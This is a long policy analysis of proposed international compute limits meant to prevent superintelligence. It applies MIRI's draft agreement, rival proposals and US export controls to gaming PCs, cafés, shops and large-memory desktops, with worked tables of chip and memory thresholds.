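MIRI regards all of the numbers in its draft as guesses and expects governments to revise them. The Director-General of the Coalition Technical Body could immediately change the training limits or the size at which a cluster is covered if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The United States and China would at first be the only members of the Council, and either could veto the change. Changes to the articles would need a consensus of the Council, which would also hold a review conference every three years.

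The Technical Body could get some of the evidence for these decisions by testing the models that developers train with its permission. If the same amount of computing power was producing more capable models than before, the research ban would be failing, and the limits would have to come down.

The drafters say the limit may need to be cut to eight H100-equivalents, the same number as in the book. This would double the time a violator needs, but if methods kept improving at the historical rate, it would offset less than eight months of progress.

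An emergency cut in the hardware limit would also be hard to carry out. MIRI expects governments to take about two years to find all clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents. Clusters of eight to 16 would be harder to find, and 30 days would barely be long enough to announce the new rule to their owners. The emergency power is better suited to the training limits, because inspectors would already be at the declared facilities and could stop a run on the day the limit changed.

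The vetoes prevent either the United States or China from raising the limit to 1,000 chips alone, but they also let either government keep it at 16, even if training comes to need less computing power. To avoid this, the agreement could borrow the falling ceiling from Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal and schedule cuts that take effect automatically unless both governments vote to stop them.

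## Gaming PCs under the wording of MIRI's draft

A gaming PC with an RTX 5090 has less than 3 percent of the computing power that MIRI's draft lets anyone keep unmonitored, so the hardware limit wouldn't affect its owner. But other rules in the draft apply to individual AI chips, and whether they would affect the owner depends on the definition of an AI chip, which the drafters left unfinished. Owners would be subject to national laws rather than the treaty itself, but those laws would have to start from the same definition.

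### Whether a gaming card is an AI chip

The draft defines AI chips as specialized circuits "designed primarily for AI computations". Its examples include GPUs, TPUs (Google's AI chips) and NPUs (the small AI processors in many laptops and phones). The term may also cover hardware "not originally designed for AI uses" if people can repurpose it effectively. A bracketed note leaves the precise definition to an annex.

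A lawyer for a gaming company would rely on the words "designed primarily", since NVIDIA designs GeForce cards mainly to run games. The list of examples also ends with "other AI accelerators", which suggests that the drafters meant GPUs built for AI. A government lawyer would reply that the list includes GPUs without qualification, that the RTX 5090 has Tensor Cores, and that NVIDIA advertises the card's AI speed. If those arguments failed, the government could still rely on the sentence on repurposed hardware. Courts also normally interpret a treaty in light of its purpose, which here is to stop anyone from building a superintelligence on unmonitored hardware. Under the current wording, the government would probably win.

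No clause in MIRI's draft exempts gaming hardware. MIRI says it chose the limits to exclude "most household and personal use", but the draft does this only through the size of the allowance. The exceptions for self-driving cars and medical technology apply to training runs, not equipment. The earlier treaty in the book's supplement has no exemption for gaming hardware either. Its *Article II* describes AI chips in the same words as the draft, and its *Article VIII* mentions consumer hardware only to restrict research on training methods optimized for it.

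The definition of an AI chip matters most for new cards. Under Article VI of the current draft, officials must track all newly produced AI chips "until they are installed in declared CCCs" (covered chip clusters). If a new gaming card counts as an AI chip, this rule leaves no lawful way for it to reach a buyer's home, even though Article V lets people keep small sets of AI chips outside declared facilities. One way to reconcile the two articles is to read Article V as protecting only the chips people already have, so that gamers could keep their PCs but not buy new cards.

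The drafters almost certainly did not intend this, since they write that monitoring consumer computers would be morally undesirable. Their commentary also suggests that inspectors could recognize AI chips partly by their circuits for multiplying matrices and their large amounts of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory used in data-center chips. The RTX 5090 has such circuits but uses ordinary graphics memory, so it is unclear whether it would count as an AI chip under this test.

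If gaming cards counted as AI chips, the draft's rules on moving and destroying chips would have odd results. A government would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval before anyone could mail a used card to a buyer, and nobody could throw away a broken card without official oversight. The Executive Council could cap annual production of the cards. The draft might also prevent NVIDIA from developing a successor to the RTX 5090, although its restriction on chip research covers only work that would materially advance superintelligence or undermine verification.

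### Five sets of hardware

The draft contains no worked examples for gaming hardware. The figures below are new calculations that apply its two limits, 16 H100-equivalents and 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, to manufacturers' specifications.

| Hardware | H100-equivalents by highest TPP | Memory | Over a limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One PC with an RTX 5090 | 0.42 | 32 GB | No |
| Workstation with four RTX PRO 6000 cards | 2 | 384 GB | No |
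| Gaming café with 50 RTX 5090 PCs | 21.2 | 1,600 GB | Yes, both |
| Shop with 130 assorted gaming cards | 23.4 | 2,000 GB | Yes, both |
| Three Mac Studios with 512 GB each | Far below 16 | 1,536 GB, if shared memory counts | Memory only |

NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell is a professional card with 96 GB of memory. Its advertised speed of about 4,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second with sparsity gives a TPP of about 8,000, half that of an H100. Someone who helped write the book's supplement expected desktop cards marketed for AI to count as AI chips. A workstation with four of these cards is well within the limits. But a visual-effects studio with four such workstations would have 1,536 GB of accelerator memory and exceed the memory limit, though its computing power would equal only about eight H100s.

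#### The café

A café with 50 top-end PCs is over the limit even if the PCs have no network connection. The draft treats chips as one cluster if they are physically co-located, if the connections between machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together over a network. Any one of these is enough. (The drafters chose 25 gigabits because it is faster than internet connections outside data centers, but ordinary office cabling carries one gigabit per machine, so 26 PCs could pass it if officials added up every link.)

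The number of PCs a café could have depends on the card and on how officials measure its speed. The next table gives the smallest number of cards that would exceed each limit.

| Card | Speed limit, by highest TPP | Speed limit, by 16-bit training speed | Memory limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 38 | 76 | 41 |
| RTX 5080 | 71 | 141 | 81 |
| RTX 5070 Ti | 91 | 181 | 81 |
| RTX 5070 | 129 | 257 | 107 |

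The draft adds up the TPP of each chip but doesn't specify a number format. Depending on the format, it would take either 38 or 76 RTX 5090s to exceed the computing limit. The choice matters less because 41 of these cards would exceed the memory limit anyway. The cheaper RTX 5080 and RTX 5070 would reach the memory limit first whichever format officials used. A café with 50 RTX 5080s would be legal, at 11.4 H100-equivalents and 800 GB, but one with 110 RTX 5070s would be illegal because it would exceed the memory limit.

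A café owner over the limit would have few good options. The café could move its chips to a monitored data center and stream its games, with some lag. Selling 13 of the 50 RTX 5090s would bring it under both limits, but the draft forbids governments to break up a set of chips so that it no longer counts as a covered cluster. This rule is meant to stop people from hiding large clusters, but it also makes it doubtful that a government could let the café sell chips to get under the limits.

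The definition doesn't mention ownership either. One of the draft's examples is three servers "residing in the same building", which suggests that chips in one building are co-located. An apartment block where 38 residents each own an RTX 5090 would then be a covered cluster, as would a hall where players had brought their own PCs for a weekend tournament. Computers that work together count wherever they are, even if the work isn't AI. That would cover Folding@home, which uses volunteers' home computers to simulate proteins, and nobody could move all of those computers to a declared facility.

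#### The shop

The shop in the example stocks 10 RTX 5090s, 20 RTX 5080s, 40 RTX 5070 Tis and 60 RTX 5070s. They are all in boxes, but the definition does not require chips to be installed or switched on, and Article V refers to unmonitored chips as "stockpiles". If boxed chips did not count, a violator could keep hundreds of them in storage until needed.

Nearly every gaming card passes through a factory or warehouse that holds far more than 38 of them. On a literal reading, almost all gaming cards would therefore start out in a covered cluster, and governments would have to list their serial numbers in a register and update it every 90 days. Large distributors could probably manage this, because they already keep detailed inventories. Waiting 14 days before each shipment would be much harder for them.

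#### The large-memory desktops

Apple announced a new version of its Mac Studio, a small desktop computer, in August 2026. Giret (2026), in *Apple's Mac Studio is Being Refreshed With M5 Ultra and M5 Max*, called the computer's M5 Ultra chip Apple's most powerful ever. The main and graphics processors share one pool of memory, which makes the computer attractive to people who want to run large AI models at home. According to TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM*, the version with 512 GB of memory starts at $22,299.

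Three of these cost about $67,000 and have 1,536 GB of memory, 20 percent over the limit. To reach the speed limit as well, each would need to be as fast as 5.3 H100s, or about 25 RTX 5090s by training speed. No desktop of this kind comes close. Smaller versions are slightly cheaper per gigabyte. The prices in Udinmwen (2026), *Two 256GB M5 Ultra systems cost $701 less than one 512GB model*, imply that six 256 GB machines, with the same total memory, would cost about $65,000. Five would have 1,280 GB, exactly the limit. The draft covers sets "greater than" the limit and describes permitted ones as "less than" it, so the status of a set exactly at the limit is unclear.

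The memory limit thus applies to hardware that costs about an eighth as much as 16 H100s. Its owner would probably be a hobbyist who wanted to run an open model too large for 1,280 GB, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro. The three computers would be legal under the earlier treaty in the supplement, which has no memory limit.

The Mac Studios might also be legal under the current draft, because it does not define accelerator memory. If the term means memory that only the accelerator can use, the Mac Studios have none. If it means the shared memory that the operating system lets the graphics processor use, and the system reserves a quarter for other work, three Mac Studios have 1,152 GB and are under the limit. If all the shared memory counts, they are over it. The last reading fits the purpose of the memory limit best, because the graphics processor can use most of that memory for training.

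But it would also cover many ordinary laptops. Most laptops without a separate graphics card share their memory too, and many contain an NPU, which the draft lists as an AI chip. A school with 81 laptops of 16 GB each would have 1,296 GB and exceed the limit. The drafters can't have meant this. Their commentary distinguishes smartphone chips from AI chips, and they would probably treat laptop chips like smartphone chips. Even so, a strict official could use the wording to classify many schools and offices as covered clusters.

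### Sales above one H100-equivalent

Someone could also build a large cluster by buying chips a few at a time. Article V therefore requires governments to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor AI chip sales and detect new covered clusters. The article sets no minimum size for the sales they should monitor, but the drafters' commentary gives a minimum of one H100-equivalent, a sixteenth of the amount a person may keep.

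The commentary does not specify whether the minimum applies to each chip or to each purchase. If it applies to each chip, no gaming card in the tables reaches it. If it applies to each purchase, three RTX 5090s bought together (1.27 H100-equivalents) would exceed it when measured by highest TPP, as would the four-card workstation. Measured by 16-bit training speed, exceeding it would take five RTX 5090s. A limit on each purchase would catch more attempts to build a cluster, but a buyer could avoid it by going to several shops, unless the shops shared their records.

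A gaming card with about 2.4 times the TPP of an RTX 5090 would exceed one H100-equivalent by itself. Governments would then have to monitor every sale of that card, including sales to gamers. The drafters decided against requiring formal registration of every chip this powerful because they expected few to be unaccounted for once governments had catalogued the large clusters. That expectation is reasonable while such chips are data-center products that cost tens of thousands of dollars, but it would be wrong if millions of gamers owned one. Monitoring would then either produce too many records to be useful or come close to the registration that the drafters wanted to avoid.

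### Members and non-members

A gaming card that is not an AI chip would still be an "advanced computer chip", a category that includes any chip made with 28-nanometer or newer technology. This covers almost every processor in a modern PC, phone or console, as well as the main chip in the original PlayStation 4 from 2013. People could buy and sell these chips freely within and between member countries. The Coalition Technical Body would have to authorize and track sales to non-members.

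The rules for AI chips are stricter. The Technical Body would track sales even among members, though it would normally approve them, and it would normally refuse sales to non-members. For an American gamer, the difference between the two categories would mostly be extra tracking, provided that Article VI allowed the card in homes at all. In a non-member country, the difference could determine whether gamers could buy new cards.

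Many gamers would be in that position at first. MIRI presents the draft as an agreement between the United States and China that other nations would join later, so Germany, Japan and Brazil would begin as non-members. MIRI regards access to chips as an incentive to join. Withholding gaming cards from non-members would strengthen that incentive, but it would also punish millions of people who have no interest in training AI. The draft does not specify whether the rules for chips also apply to finished products containing them, or to a traveler who takes a laptop to a non-member country.

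### What an annex would have to settle

The most urgent change is to define separately which chips count toward the size of a cluster and which chips governments must track one by one. The draft uses one definition for both. Gaming cards should count toward the cluster limit, because 50 RTX 5090s have the same computing power in a café as in a hidden laboratory. There is much less reason to track each card from the factory. An annex could limit individual tracking to chips that exceed one H100-equivalent or use high-bandwidth memory. This would exempt every gaming card in the tables without relying on how manufacturers label their products. The speed threshold would need revising as gaming cards improved.

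The annex should also name the number format for calculating TPP. When measuring cluster size, it could count chips together only if the same person or organization controls them or they are used together for AI. That would exclude apartment blocks, tournaments and Folding@home but not the café, so cafés and school laboratories would need their own rule. They could register their PCs and accept occasional inspections instead of moving the PCs to a data center. They should also be free to comply by selling some of them. Shops could report their stock and any unusually large sales.

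The simplest solution for memory would be to apply the 1,280 GB limit only to sets of chips that also have some minimum speed, such as four H100-equivalents. This would exempt schools with ordinary laptops and probably hobbyists with three Mac Studios, however officials classified shared memory. On the drafters' assumptions, hardware at that speed would need eight years to reach 10^24 FLOP. A violator could still combine several exempt sets, but would need at least four to match the speed of the 16 H100s that the draft already allows people to keep unmonitored.

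## Proposals with higher hardware limits or none

MIRI's limit is low enough that a gaming café can exceed it. Other groups that want to prevent superintelligence would let people keep far more hardware, and some would not limit it at all. Those that set a limit usually state it in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). An H100 performs just under 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits, so 10^17 FLOP/s is about 100 H100s, or 480 RTX 5090s by 16-bit training speed, and 10^18 FLOP/s is about 1,000 H100s or 4,800 RTX 5090s.

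### Licenses for data centers

*A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) is a plan from the campaign group ControlAI to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. Governments would use the time to build international institutions for overseeing AI, and then to work out how to develop it under human control. According to the comparison by Koopmanschap and Barten, the plan requires a license for hardware above 10^17 FLOP/s and prohibits hardware above 10^19 FLOP/s, or about 10,000 H100s. It also requires a license for training above 10^25 FLOP and prohibits training above 10^27 FLOP. The upper hardware limit is the most drastic of these, since developers of frontier models already exceed it.

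The lower limit matters more to small owners. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief for legislators with the same licensing levels, applies this limit to cloud service providers and data centers, which would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are. The brief has no exemption for consumer devices, but one is hardly necessary because a person with a gaming PC is neither a cloud provider nor a data center.

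It is harder to say whether a business with many gaming PCs would need a license. The café with 50 RTX 5090s reaches about 10^16 FLOP/s at 16 bits, a tenth of the licensing level, but the brief doesn't specify a number format. In a 4-bit format the café reaches 8.4 × 10^16, just under the licensing level. At the speed NVIDIA advertises, it reaches 1.7 × 10^17, which exceeds that level, and the café might then need a license if a regulator decided it was a data center.

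ControlAI doesn't say how it derived 10^17. A cluster just below that level, using 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed, would need a little over three years to reach 10^25 FLOP, the level at which training needs a license, and 317 years to reach the prohibited 10^27. The hardware license therefore covers roughly the people who could do a training run that needs a license within three years, which seems a sensible place to start checking.

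Hobbyists would notice the software rules before the hardware rules. Anyone who builds an application on a licensed model would need an application license, and ControlAI wants this requirement to cover changes that make the model more capable. Approval would be automatic if the application added no significant capability. Under ControlAI's brief for the United States, developers would also have to declare the application's purpose and economic sector. Someone who fine-tuned a licensed open model on a gaming PC could therefore need a license for the resulting model, but not for the PC.

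ControlAI would also prohibit some kinds of AI regardless of computing power, including AI systems that improve or develop other AI systems. A commenter on an online summary of *A Narrow Path* suspected that this rule would be either too unpopular to enact or too weak to be useful. The authors replied that it covered only "found systems", meaning AI produced by mathematical optimization rather than written by hand, so it would not affect most software. Another reader asked whether that included nearly all useful AI, such as ChatGPT. It seems to, because developers find the parameters of every large neural network by optimization. Read literally, the rule could make it illegal for a student to ask a chatbot on a home computer to improve another model.

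### Limits on fast clusters and fast-running AI

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) has the highest hardware limit of the detailed proposals. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, wants to prevent superintelligence and AI that combines high capability, generality and autonomy. Companies could keep building what he calls Tool AI, in which at least one of those properties is weak or absent. He would prohibit any model whose total compute exceeded 10^27 FLOP, more than anyone had used when he wrote.

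His other cap, 10^20 FLOP/s, limits how fast an AI system may run. It is easy to mistake for a limit on ownership, especially as Koopmanschap and Barten list it beside the 10^19 in *A Narrow Path*. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* define the rate as the computation that goes into the next output, divided by the time between outputs. For a single model running steadily, this is about the speed of the cluster it runs on. A company could own several clusters of 100,000 H100s each, as long as it didn't use them together to run one system.

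The hardware limit is 10^18 FLOP/s. The example law in the appendixes would require chipmakers to build controls into their AI hardware. A cluster of that speed with fast connections between its chips would work only with regular permission from a remote "governor", which would receive reports of what the cluster had done and requests to do more. Developers would separately have to report any model that used over 10^25 FLOP or ran faster than 10^18 FLOP/s. A cluster running at 10^18 FLOP/s takes about four months to perform 10^25 operations.

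Aguirre estimates that 10^18 FLOP/s corresponds to about 1,000 H100s or 100 of NVIDIA's newer B200s. But a B200 is far less than ten times as fast as an H100 at 16 bits, so the second estimate must rely on a shorter number format. If officials measured gaming cards the same way, at 4 bits, about 600 RTX 5090s would reach 10^18 FLOP/s, instead of the 4,800 needed at 16 bits.

Aguirre is also the most explicit about consumers. He expects most of them to be "largely unaffected", because their hardware is far less powerful than the hardware for advanced AI and the legal duties would fall on a few big companies. The condition about fast connections also protects consumers, since five thousand gaming PCs on ordinary office cabling would probably not count as a cluster. Neither would the PCs in an apartment block or those of Folding@home volunteers.

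He concedes that faster chips may change this, and that the limit could eventually apply even to individual GPUs. At 10^18 FLOP/s that is a long way off, because a single card would have to be 4,800 times as fast as an RTX 5090 at 16 bits. It would happen much sooner if better training methods made a lower limit necessary, which the appendixes would let an international agency set.

Aguirre's way of counting compute could cause problems for home users before then. His count for a fine-tuned model includes all the computation that went into the original, and his count for a distilled model (a small one trained on a larger one's outputs) includes the larger model's. Someone could fine-tune an open model in an afternoon and end up with one that counted as more than 10^25 FLOP. The example law avoids most of this problem by registering only training runs by companies.

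### Controls built into AI chips

A third approach regulates types of chip instead of quantities. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, call theirs a Compute Pause Button. It is meant to let governments halt training above a chosen total by controlling the chips that make such training possible. They mention 10^25 FLOP as a ceiling and 10^20 FLOP/s as a cluster speed, but only as examples from regulatory proposals. Koopmanschap and Barten later listed 10^25 as the plan's training limit, with no limit on speed. (Koopmanschap worked on both papers.)

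There is no set amount of hardware that a person may keep unmonitored. A home computer differs from a regulated one in its type of chip, since the controls cover "high-performance AI chips" and clusters on the scale of a data center.

One control is offline licensing, which gives each chip a budget of operations. Built-in software counts the operations and shuts down or severely slows the chip when the budget runs out. The owner then needs a new license, which an authority can refuse. The chip doesn't need an internet connection, because someone can deliver the license on a disk or memory stick. Intel already sells server processors with features that customers unlock later in a similar way. Al Ramiah and colleagues think a version for existing AI chips could be ready within a year, though a well-funded owner might tamper with it. A safer version, with a second processor inside a sealed box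 monitoring everything the chip does, would take several years of research.

A rule based on chip type treats one gaming card the same as 10,000. It either lets a person legally own all 10,000 or requires a license for even a single card to keep working. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* points out that some gaming cards handle heavy computing well enough to be potential substitutes for data-center chips, so exempting them carries some risk.

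A generous training budget for each card would not by itself prevent large training runs. Suppose that every gaming card could perform 10^22 FLOP of AI training before it needed a license. An RTX 5090 would take a year and a half of nonstop training to reach that limit, so no gamer would notice it. But a thousand of these cards could together reach 10^25 FLOP without any of them exceeding its budget. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that people could split up a training run like this, and suggest adding limits on cluster size. Those limits would again raise the question of how many chips a person may connect.

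They are doubtful about another control, which would limit how many chips can exchange data or how quickly. Researchers at Google DeepMind have trained large models with about a hundredth of the bandwidth that such training used to need, and the models performed about as well. This is also a problem for Aguirre's hardware rule, which exempts gaming cafés by covering only clusters with fast connections. If slow connections become good enough for training, violators will be able to use them to avoid the rule.

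Al Ramiah and colleagues considered using memory speed or connection speed as a trigger for the pause, but decided that both were too complicated and variable. Three desktop computers can exceed MIRI's memory limit, which suggests that keeping the trigger simple was the right choice. An expert panel would regularly revise the FLOP limit, and would have reason to lower it if a new model matched the previous best on a broad set of tests with less computation.

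Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggested a similar mechanism in January 2025 for a much shorter pause. Governments would prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical time. Industrial-scale AI chips, but not consumer hardware, would need new digital signatures from international bodies every week to keep running.

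The exemption is much easier to defend for a pause this short. To repeat one of the largest training runs of 2025 (about 5 × 10^26 FLOP) within a year, a violator would need about 75,000 RTX 5090s working together at half their 8-bit speed, and even smuggling so many cards into one project would be hard to hide. Over 20 years, about 3,800 cards would be enough, even if training methods did not improve.

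### Limits on models alone

The oldest of these proposals were much stricter about training. *Taking control* (2023) recommended a worldwide cap of 10^24 FLOP, which it said was about the size of ChatGPT, enforced by a multinational institution. Andrea Miotti, the lead author of *A Narrow Path*, had helped write a draft treaty with the same cap. The treaty's members would regulate AI systems between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP and review the cap every year.

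The draft treaty sets no hardware allowance. Governments would report "large concentrations" of advanced hardware, but the treaty gives no number for "large". It defines advanced hardware as powerful chips that people can use to build AI systems above 10^21 FLOP. An RTX 5090 could perform that many operations in about 55 days, so gaming cards arguably qualify. However, a card or two at home would not be a large concentration.

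The treaty's rules on models would affect home users much more. Governments would prohibit possessing and using systems above 10^24 FLOP, as well as developing them. The open model gpt-oss-120B exceeds that limit, and a compressed copy fits on one RTX PRO 6000 in a desktop PC. The treaty would ban the model but allow the card, while MIRI's draft would allow both.

The treaty also defines a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers. Developers mostly train large models with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so a violator could argue that most of the computation didn't count. MIRI's rule of taking the higher of two counts prevents this.

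By 2025 Miotti and colleagues had settled on a prohibition a thousand times higher than the earlier cap of 10^24 FLOP. One likely reason is that models had grown. The earlier cap was close to the training compute of the largest models when ChatGPT was new, but by mid-2025 dozens of models had exceeded it.

### Why the limits differ so much

The table compares the limits. The last column shows how long a violator with the largest unmonitored cluster would need to complete a prohibited training run, under MIRI's usual assumptions.

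| Proposal | Prohibited training | Hardware free of oversight | RTX 5090s, by 16-bit speed | Time to reach the prohibited total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Over 10^24 FLOP (in its supplement) | 8 H100s | 38 | 4 years |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Over 10^24 FLOP | 16 H100-equivalents | 76 | 2 years |
| *A Narrow Path* | Over 10^27 FLOP | 10^17 FLOP/s, about 100 H100s | 480 | 317 years |
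| *Keep the Future Human* | Over 10^27 FLOP | 10^18 FLOP/s in a fast cluster, about 1,000 H100s | 4,800 | 32 years |
| Compute Pause Button | Over 10^25 FLOP | Depends on the type of chip | No number | Not applicable |
| Draft treaty with Miotti | Over 10^24 FLOP | Anything short of a "large concentration" | No number | Not applicable |
| Buterin | No fixed total | All consumer hardware | No limit | Not applicable |

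Aguirre's hardware limit is about 63 times MIRI's and 126 times the book's. But MIRI's is the loosest of the four numerical limits relative to the training each plan prohibits. With MIRI's two-year margin, Aguirre's plan could have allowed 16,000 H100s.

The disagreement is mainly about how much computation is dangerous. If MIRI is right to worry about training runs of 10^24 FLOP, neither of the higher limits would provide much protection, because a cluster at the licensing level of *A Narrow Path* could complete such a run in four months, and a cluster at Aguirre's limit could complete one in 12 days. If nothing below 10^27 FLOP is dangerous, MIRI's limit of 16 H100s is needlessly strict, because those chips would need 2,000 years to do that much computation.

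Aguirre acknowledges in *Keep the Future Human* that the 10^27 FLOP cap could still allow "some powerful and dangerous systems" and treats it as a backstop against runaway superintelligence. For other risks, he relies on safety licensing and on strict liability, under which developers of the most dangerous systems would be responsible for any harm even if they had been careful. In some cases executives could go to prison. He would exempt models well below the caps from strict liability, and these would almost certainly include anything trained from scratch at home.

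This is a good reason to accept a higher training cap for companies that operate openly, but a weaker reason to accept a higher hardware allowance. A lawsuit can deter a company with investors and a known address, but the allowance matters most for people who train in secret, who may expect never to face a court. If 10^25 FLOP is enough to build something dangerous, Aguirre's limit would let them build it in about four months without a governor's permission.

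The length of a pause only partly explains how much hardware a proposal allows. Buterin can exempt consumer hardware because the pause would last only a year or two, but *A Narrow Path* aims for a 20-year pause and still allows six times as much hardware as MIRI's draft.

The rules on research don't explain the difference in hardware limits either. A plan that stopped research on better training methods could safely allow more hardware, because the computation needed for dangerous AI would fall more slowly. But Scher and colleagues have a low hardware limit even though they restrict research. Aguirre allows more hardware without a general ban on research, and expects companies that can't build bigger systems to spend their money on making smaller ones better. That would probably speed up the improvements that make a hardware limit unsafe. A commenter on *A Narrow Path* similarly objected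 that monitoring large data centers does little to stop progress in algorithms.

Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given performance fell 2.5-fold each year. If the same were true of dangerous AI, his 32-year margin would shrink to two years after only three years of the pause. The 317-year margin in *A Narrow Path* would shrink to two years after about five and a half years, a little over a quarter of the delay the plan seeks. Both plans would let officials lower the limits, and on these figures they would need to start within the first few years. They could lower them a long way before affecting gamers. *A Narrow Path* could cut its hardware limit by 90%, to about 10 H100s, and still allow 47 RTX 5090s by 16-bit speed, though the café with 50 would then need a license.

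## How US export controls have treated gaming cards

None of the limits compared so far has become law, but US export controls have set performance limits for AI chips since 2022. One of these now falls between NVIDIA's two fastest gaming cards. Unlike a pause, the controls are meant to hold back China's military use of AI while American companies keep developing AI. But BIS officials have had to work out how to restrict AI chips without restricting games, and a treaty's drafters would face the same problem.

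### The line at 4,800

The first rule, from October 2022, required a license only for chips that met two criteria. The first was a score of at least 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processed. NVIDIA's A100, its main data-center chip of the previous two years, scored 4,992. The second was the ability to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The RTX 4090, a gaming card that NVIDIA released the same month, exceeded the first threshold. But it connects through an ordinary PC slot, which kept it far below the second, so NVIDIA could keep selling it in China.

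NVIDIA also used the second test, on connection speed, to keep selling data-center chips in China. It made the A800, an A100 with its connection slowed to 400 gigabytes per second, and later a similar version of the H100. The Bureau of Industry and Security responded a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which dropped the connection test and kept the figure of 4,800, now expressed as TPP (speed times bit length).

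The new rule treats data-center chips more strictly than other chips. A data-center chip needs a license if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters) is at least 5.92. Milder restrictions apply to some chips below those levels. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, explains that BIS wanted to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones that had the same total computing power.

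Only the 4,800 line applies to chips not designed or marketed for data centers. This spares most gaming cards. An RTX 5080 has a TPP of 3,602 and an area of 378 square millimeters, so its density is about 9.5. It doesn't need a license for China, though a data-center chip with the same figures would.

The RTX 4090 was too fast for this exemption. NVIDIA advertises the card at 1,321 trillion AI operations per second, at 8 bits and with sparsity. Halving that figure to exclude sparsity and multiplying by 8 for the bit length gives a TPP of 5,284, which is 10 percent over the limit. In an October 2023 investor filing, NVIDIA listed the RTX 4090 among the products the rule affected, along with the A100 and H100.

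The rule left a way to export the card to China. Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) describes a new license exception, Notified Advanced Computing, which covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more if they are not meant for data centers. An exporter tells BIS about a planned shipment to China and may go ahead unless BIS requires a license. This process is workable for a few large orders but awkward for a product that shops restock every week, which is probably why NVIDIA designed a slower card.

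### Cards designed to fit under the line

NVIDIA has made three such cards for China. The table gives their TPP, calculated from the AI speeds that NVIDIA advertises.

| Card | Released | TPP | Compared with 4,800 | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | October 2022 | 5,284 | 10 percent above | 24 GB |
| RTX 4090 D | December 2023 | 4,708 | 2 percent below | 24 GB |
| RTX 5090 | January 2025 | 6,704 | 40 percent above | 32 GB |
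| RTX 5090 D | January 2025 | 4,750 | 1 percent below | 32 GB |
| RTX 5090 D V2 | August 2025 | 4,750 | 1 percent below | 24 GB |

NVIDIA switched off about a ninth of the processing cores in the RTX 4090 D, which also made the card somewhat slower in games. It targeted AI performance more narrowly with the RTX 5090 D, which has all the cores of the RTX 5090 but 29 percent less advertised AI speed.

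The V2 has the same AI speed as the RTX 5090 D, but its memory is a quarter smaller and a quarter slower. Nvidia probably reduced the memory because in April 2025 the US government began to require licenses for some chips based on their memory or connection speed, even if their TPP was low. Воробьев (2026), in *Обзор видеоускорителя Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090D v2*, found a V2 card about 5 percent slower than the RTX 5090 in games at high resolutions. The restrictions mattered mainly for work with current AI models.

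Card makers are still releasing new versions. Mujtaba (2026) reports in *Colorful Says China Never Actually Banned the RTX 5090 D v2* that the Chinese manufacturer Colorful denied that China had banned the card and launched a model for overclocking, or running a chip faster than its official speed. A card rated at 4,750 would pass 4,800 if it ran about 1 percent faster. The rule applies to the product as sold, so the sale stays legal even if the buyer speeds up the card afterwards.

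NVIDIA did the same with data-center chips. Its H20, made for China after the 2023 rule, has a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which the milder restrictions on chips of moderate density begin.

A performance threshold for each chip does not limit how many chips a customer may buy. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year* reported that chips complying with the export rules had flooded the Chinese market. A million chips with a TPP of 2,400 each would have the combined performance of about 150,000 H100s. They would be less convenient to train on and use more electricity, but those differences would matter little to someone trying to enforce a cap of 10^24 FLOP.

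### An allowance of 1,700 H100s a year

The Bureau of Industry and Security came closest to limiting the quantity of chips exported in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* would have required a license to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for close allies and others. Harithas (2025) observes that earlier rules had simply restricted exports to China and a few other countries, whereas this one also set how many chips each country could import and how their owners had to secure them.

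According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, most countries would each have had a quota of 790 million TPP, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips, which they could have doubled through an agreement with the United States.

Small buyers would have been exempt from both the license and the quota. Under the Low Processing Performance exception, each final recipient could have imported up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year, according to *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rulemaking* (2025). An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the limit equals almost exactly 1,700 H100s. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) probably started from that number of chips and rounded the result. The exception would have applied everywhere except in arms-embargoed countries, according to BIS's announcement of the rule.

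This allowance of 1,700 H100s a year is the closest any government has come to the kind MIRI proposes, but it is 106 times as large as MIRI's limit of 16. On MIRI's usual assumptions, 1,700 H100s would perform 10^24 FLOP in a week. The allowance also reset every January, so a company that used it in full for three years would have owned 5,100 H100s, whereas MIRI's limit applies to everything an owner has at one time.

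Buyers using this exception would still have had to inform BIS, according to *Computational Resource Control*, a paper from the Indian defense research institute MP-IDSA. A separate exception covered retail purchases of GPUs, such as those in gaming systems. BIS thus planned to treat gamers separately from small laboratories and companies, a distinction MIRI's draft does not make.

Because small purchases did not count toward a country's quota, 30 buyers using their full allowance could have imported as much in one year as the quota allowed in total. BIS could accept this because its main concerns were very large data centers and chips reaching China through other countries, but a treaty meant to prevent training runs of 10^24 FLOP could not. The treaty would also need rules for when companies with the same owner count as one buyer, since an owner could otherwise set up a new company for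 every 1,700 chips.

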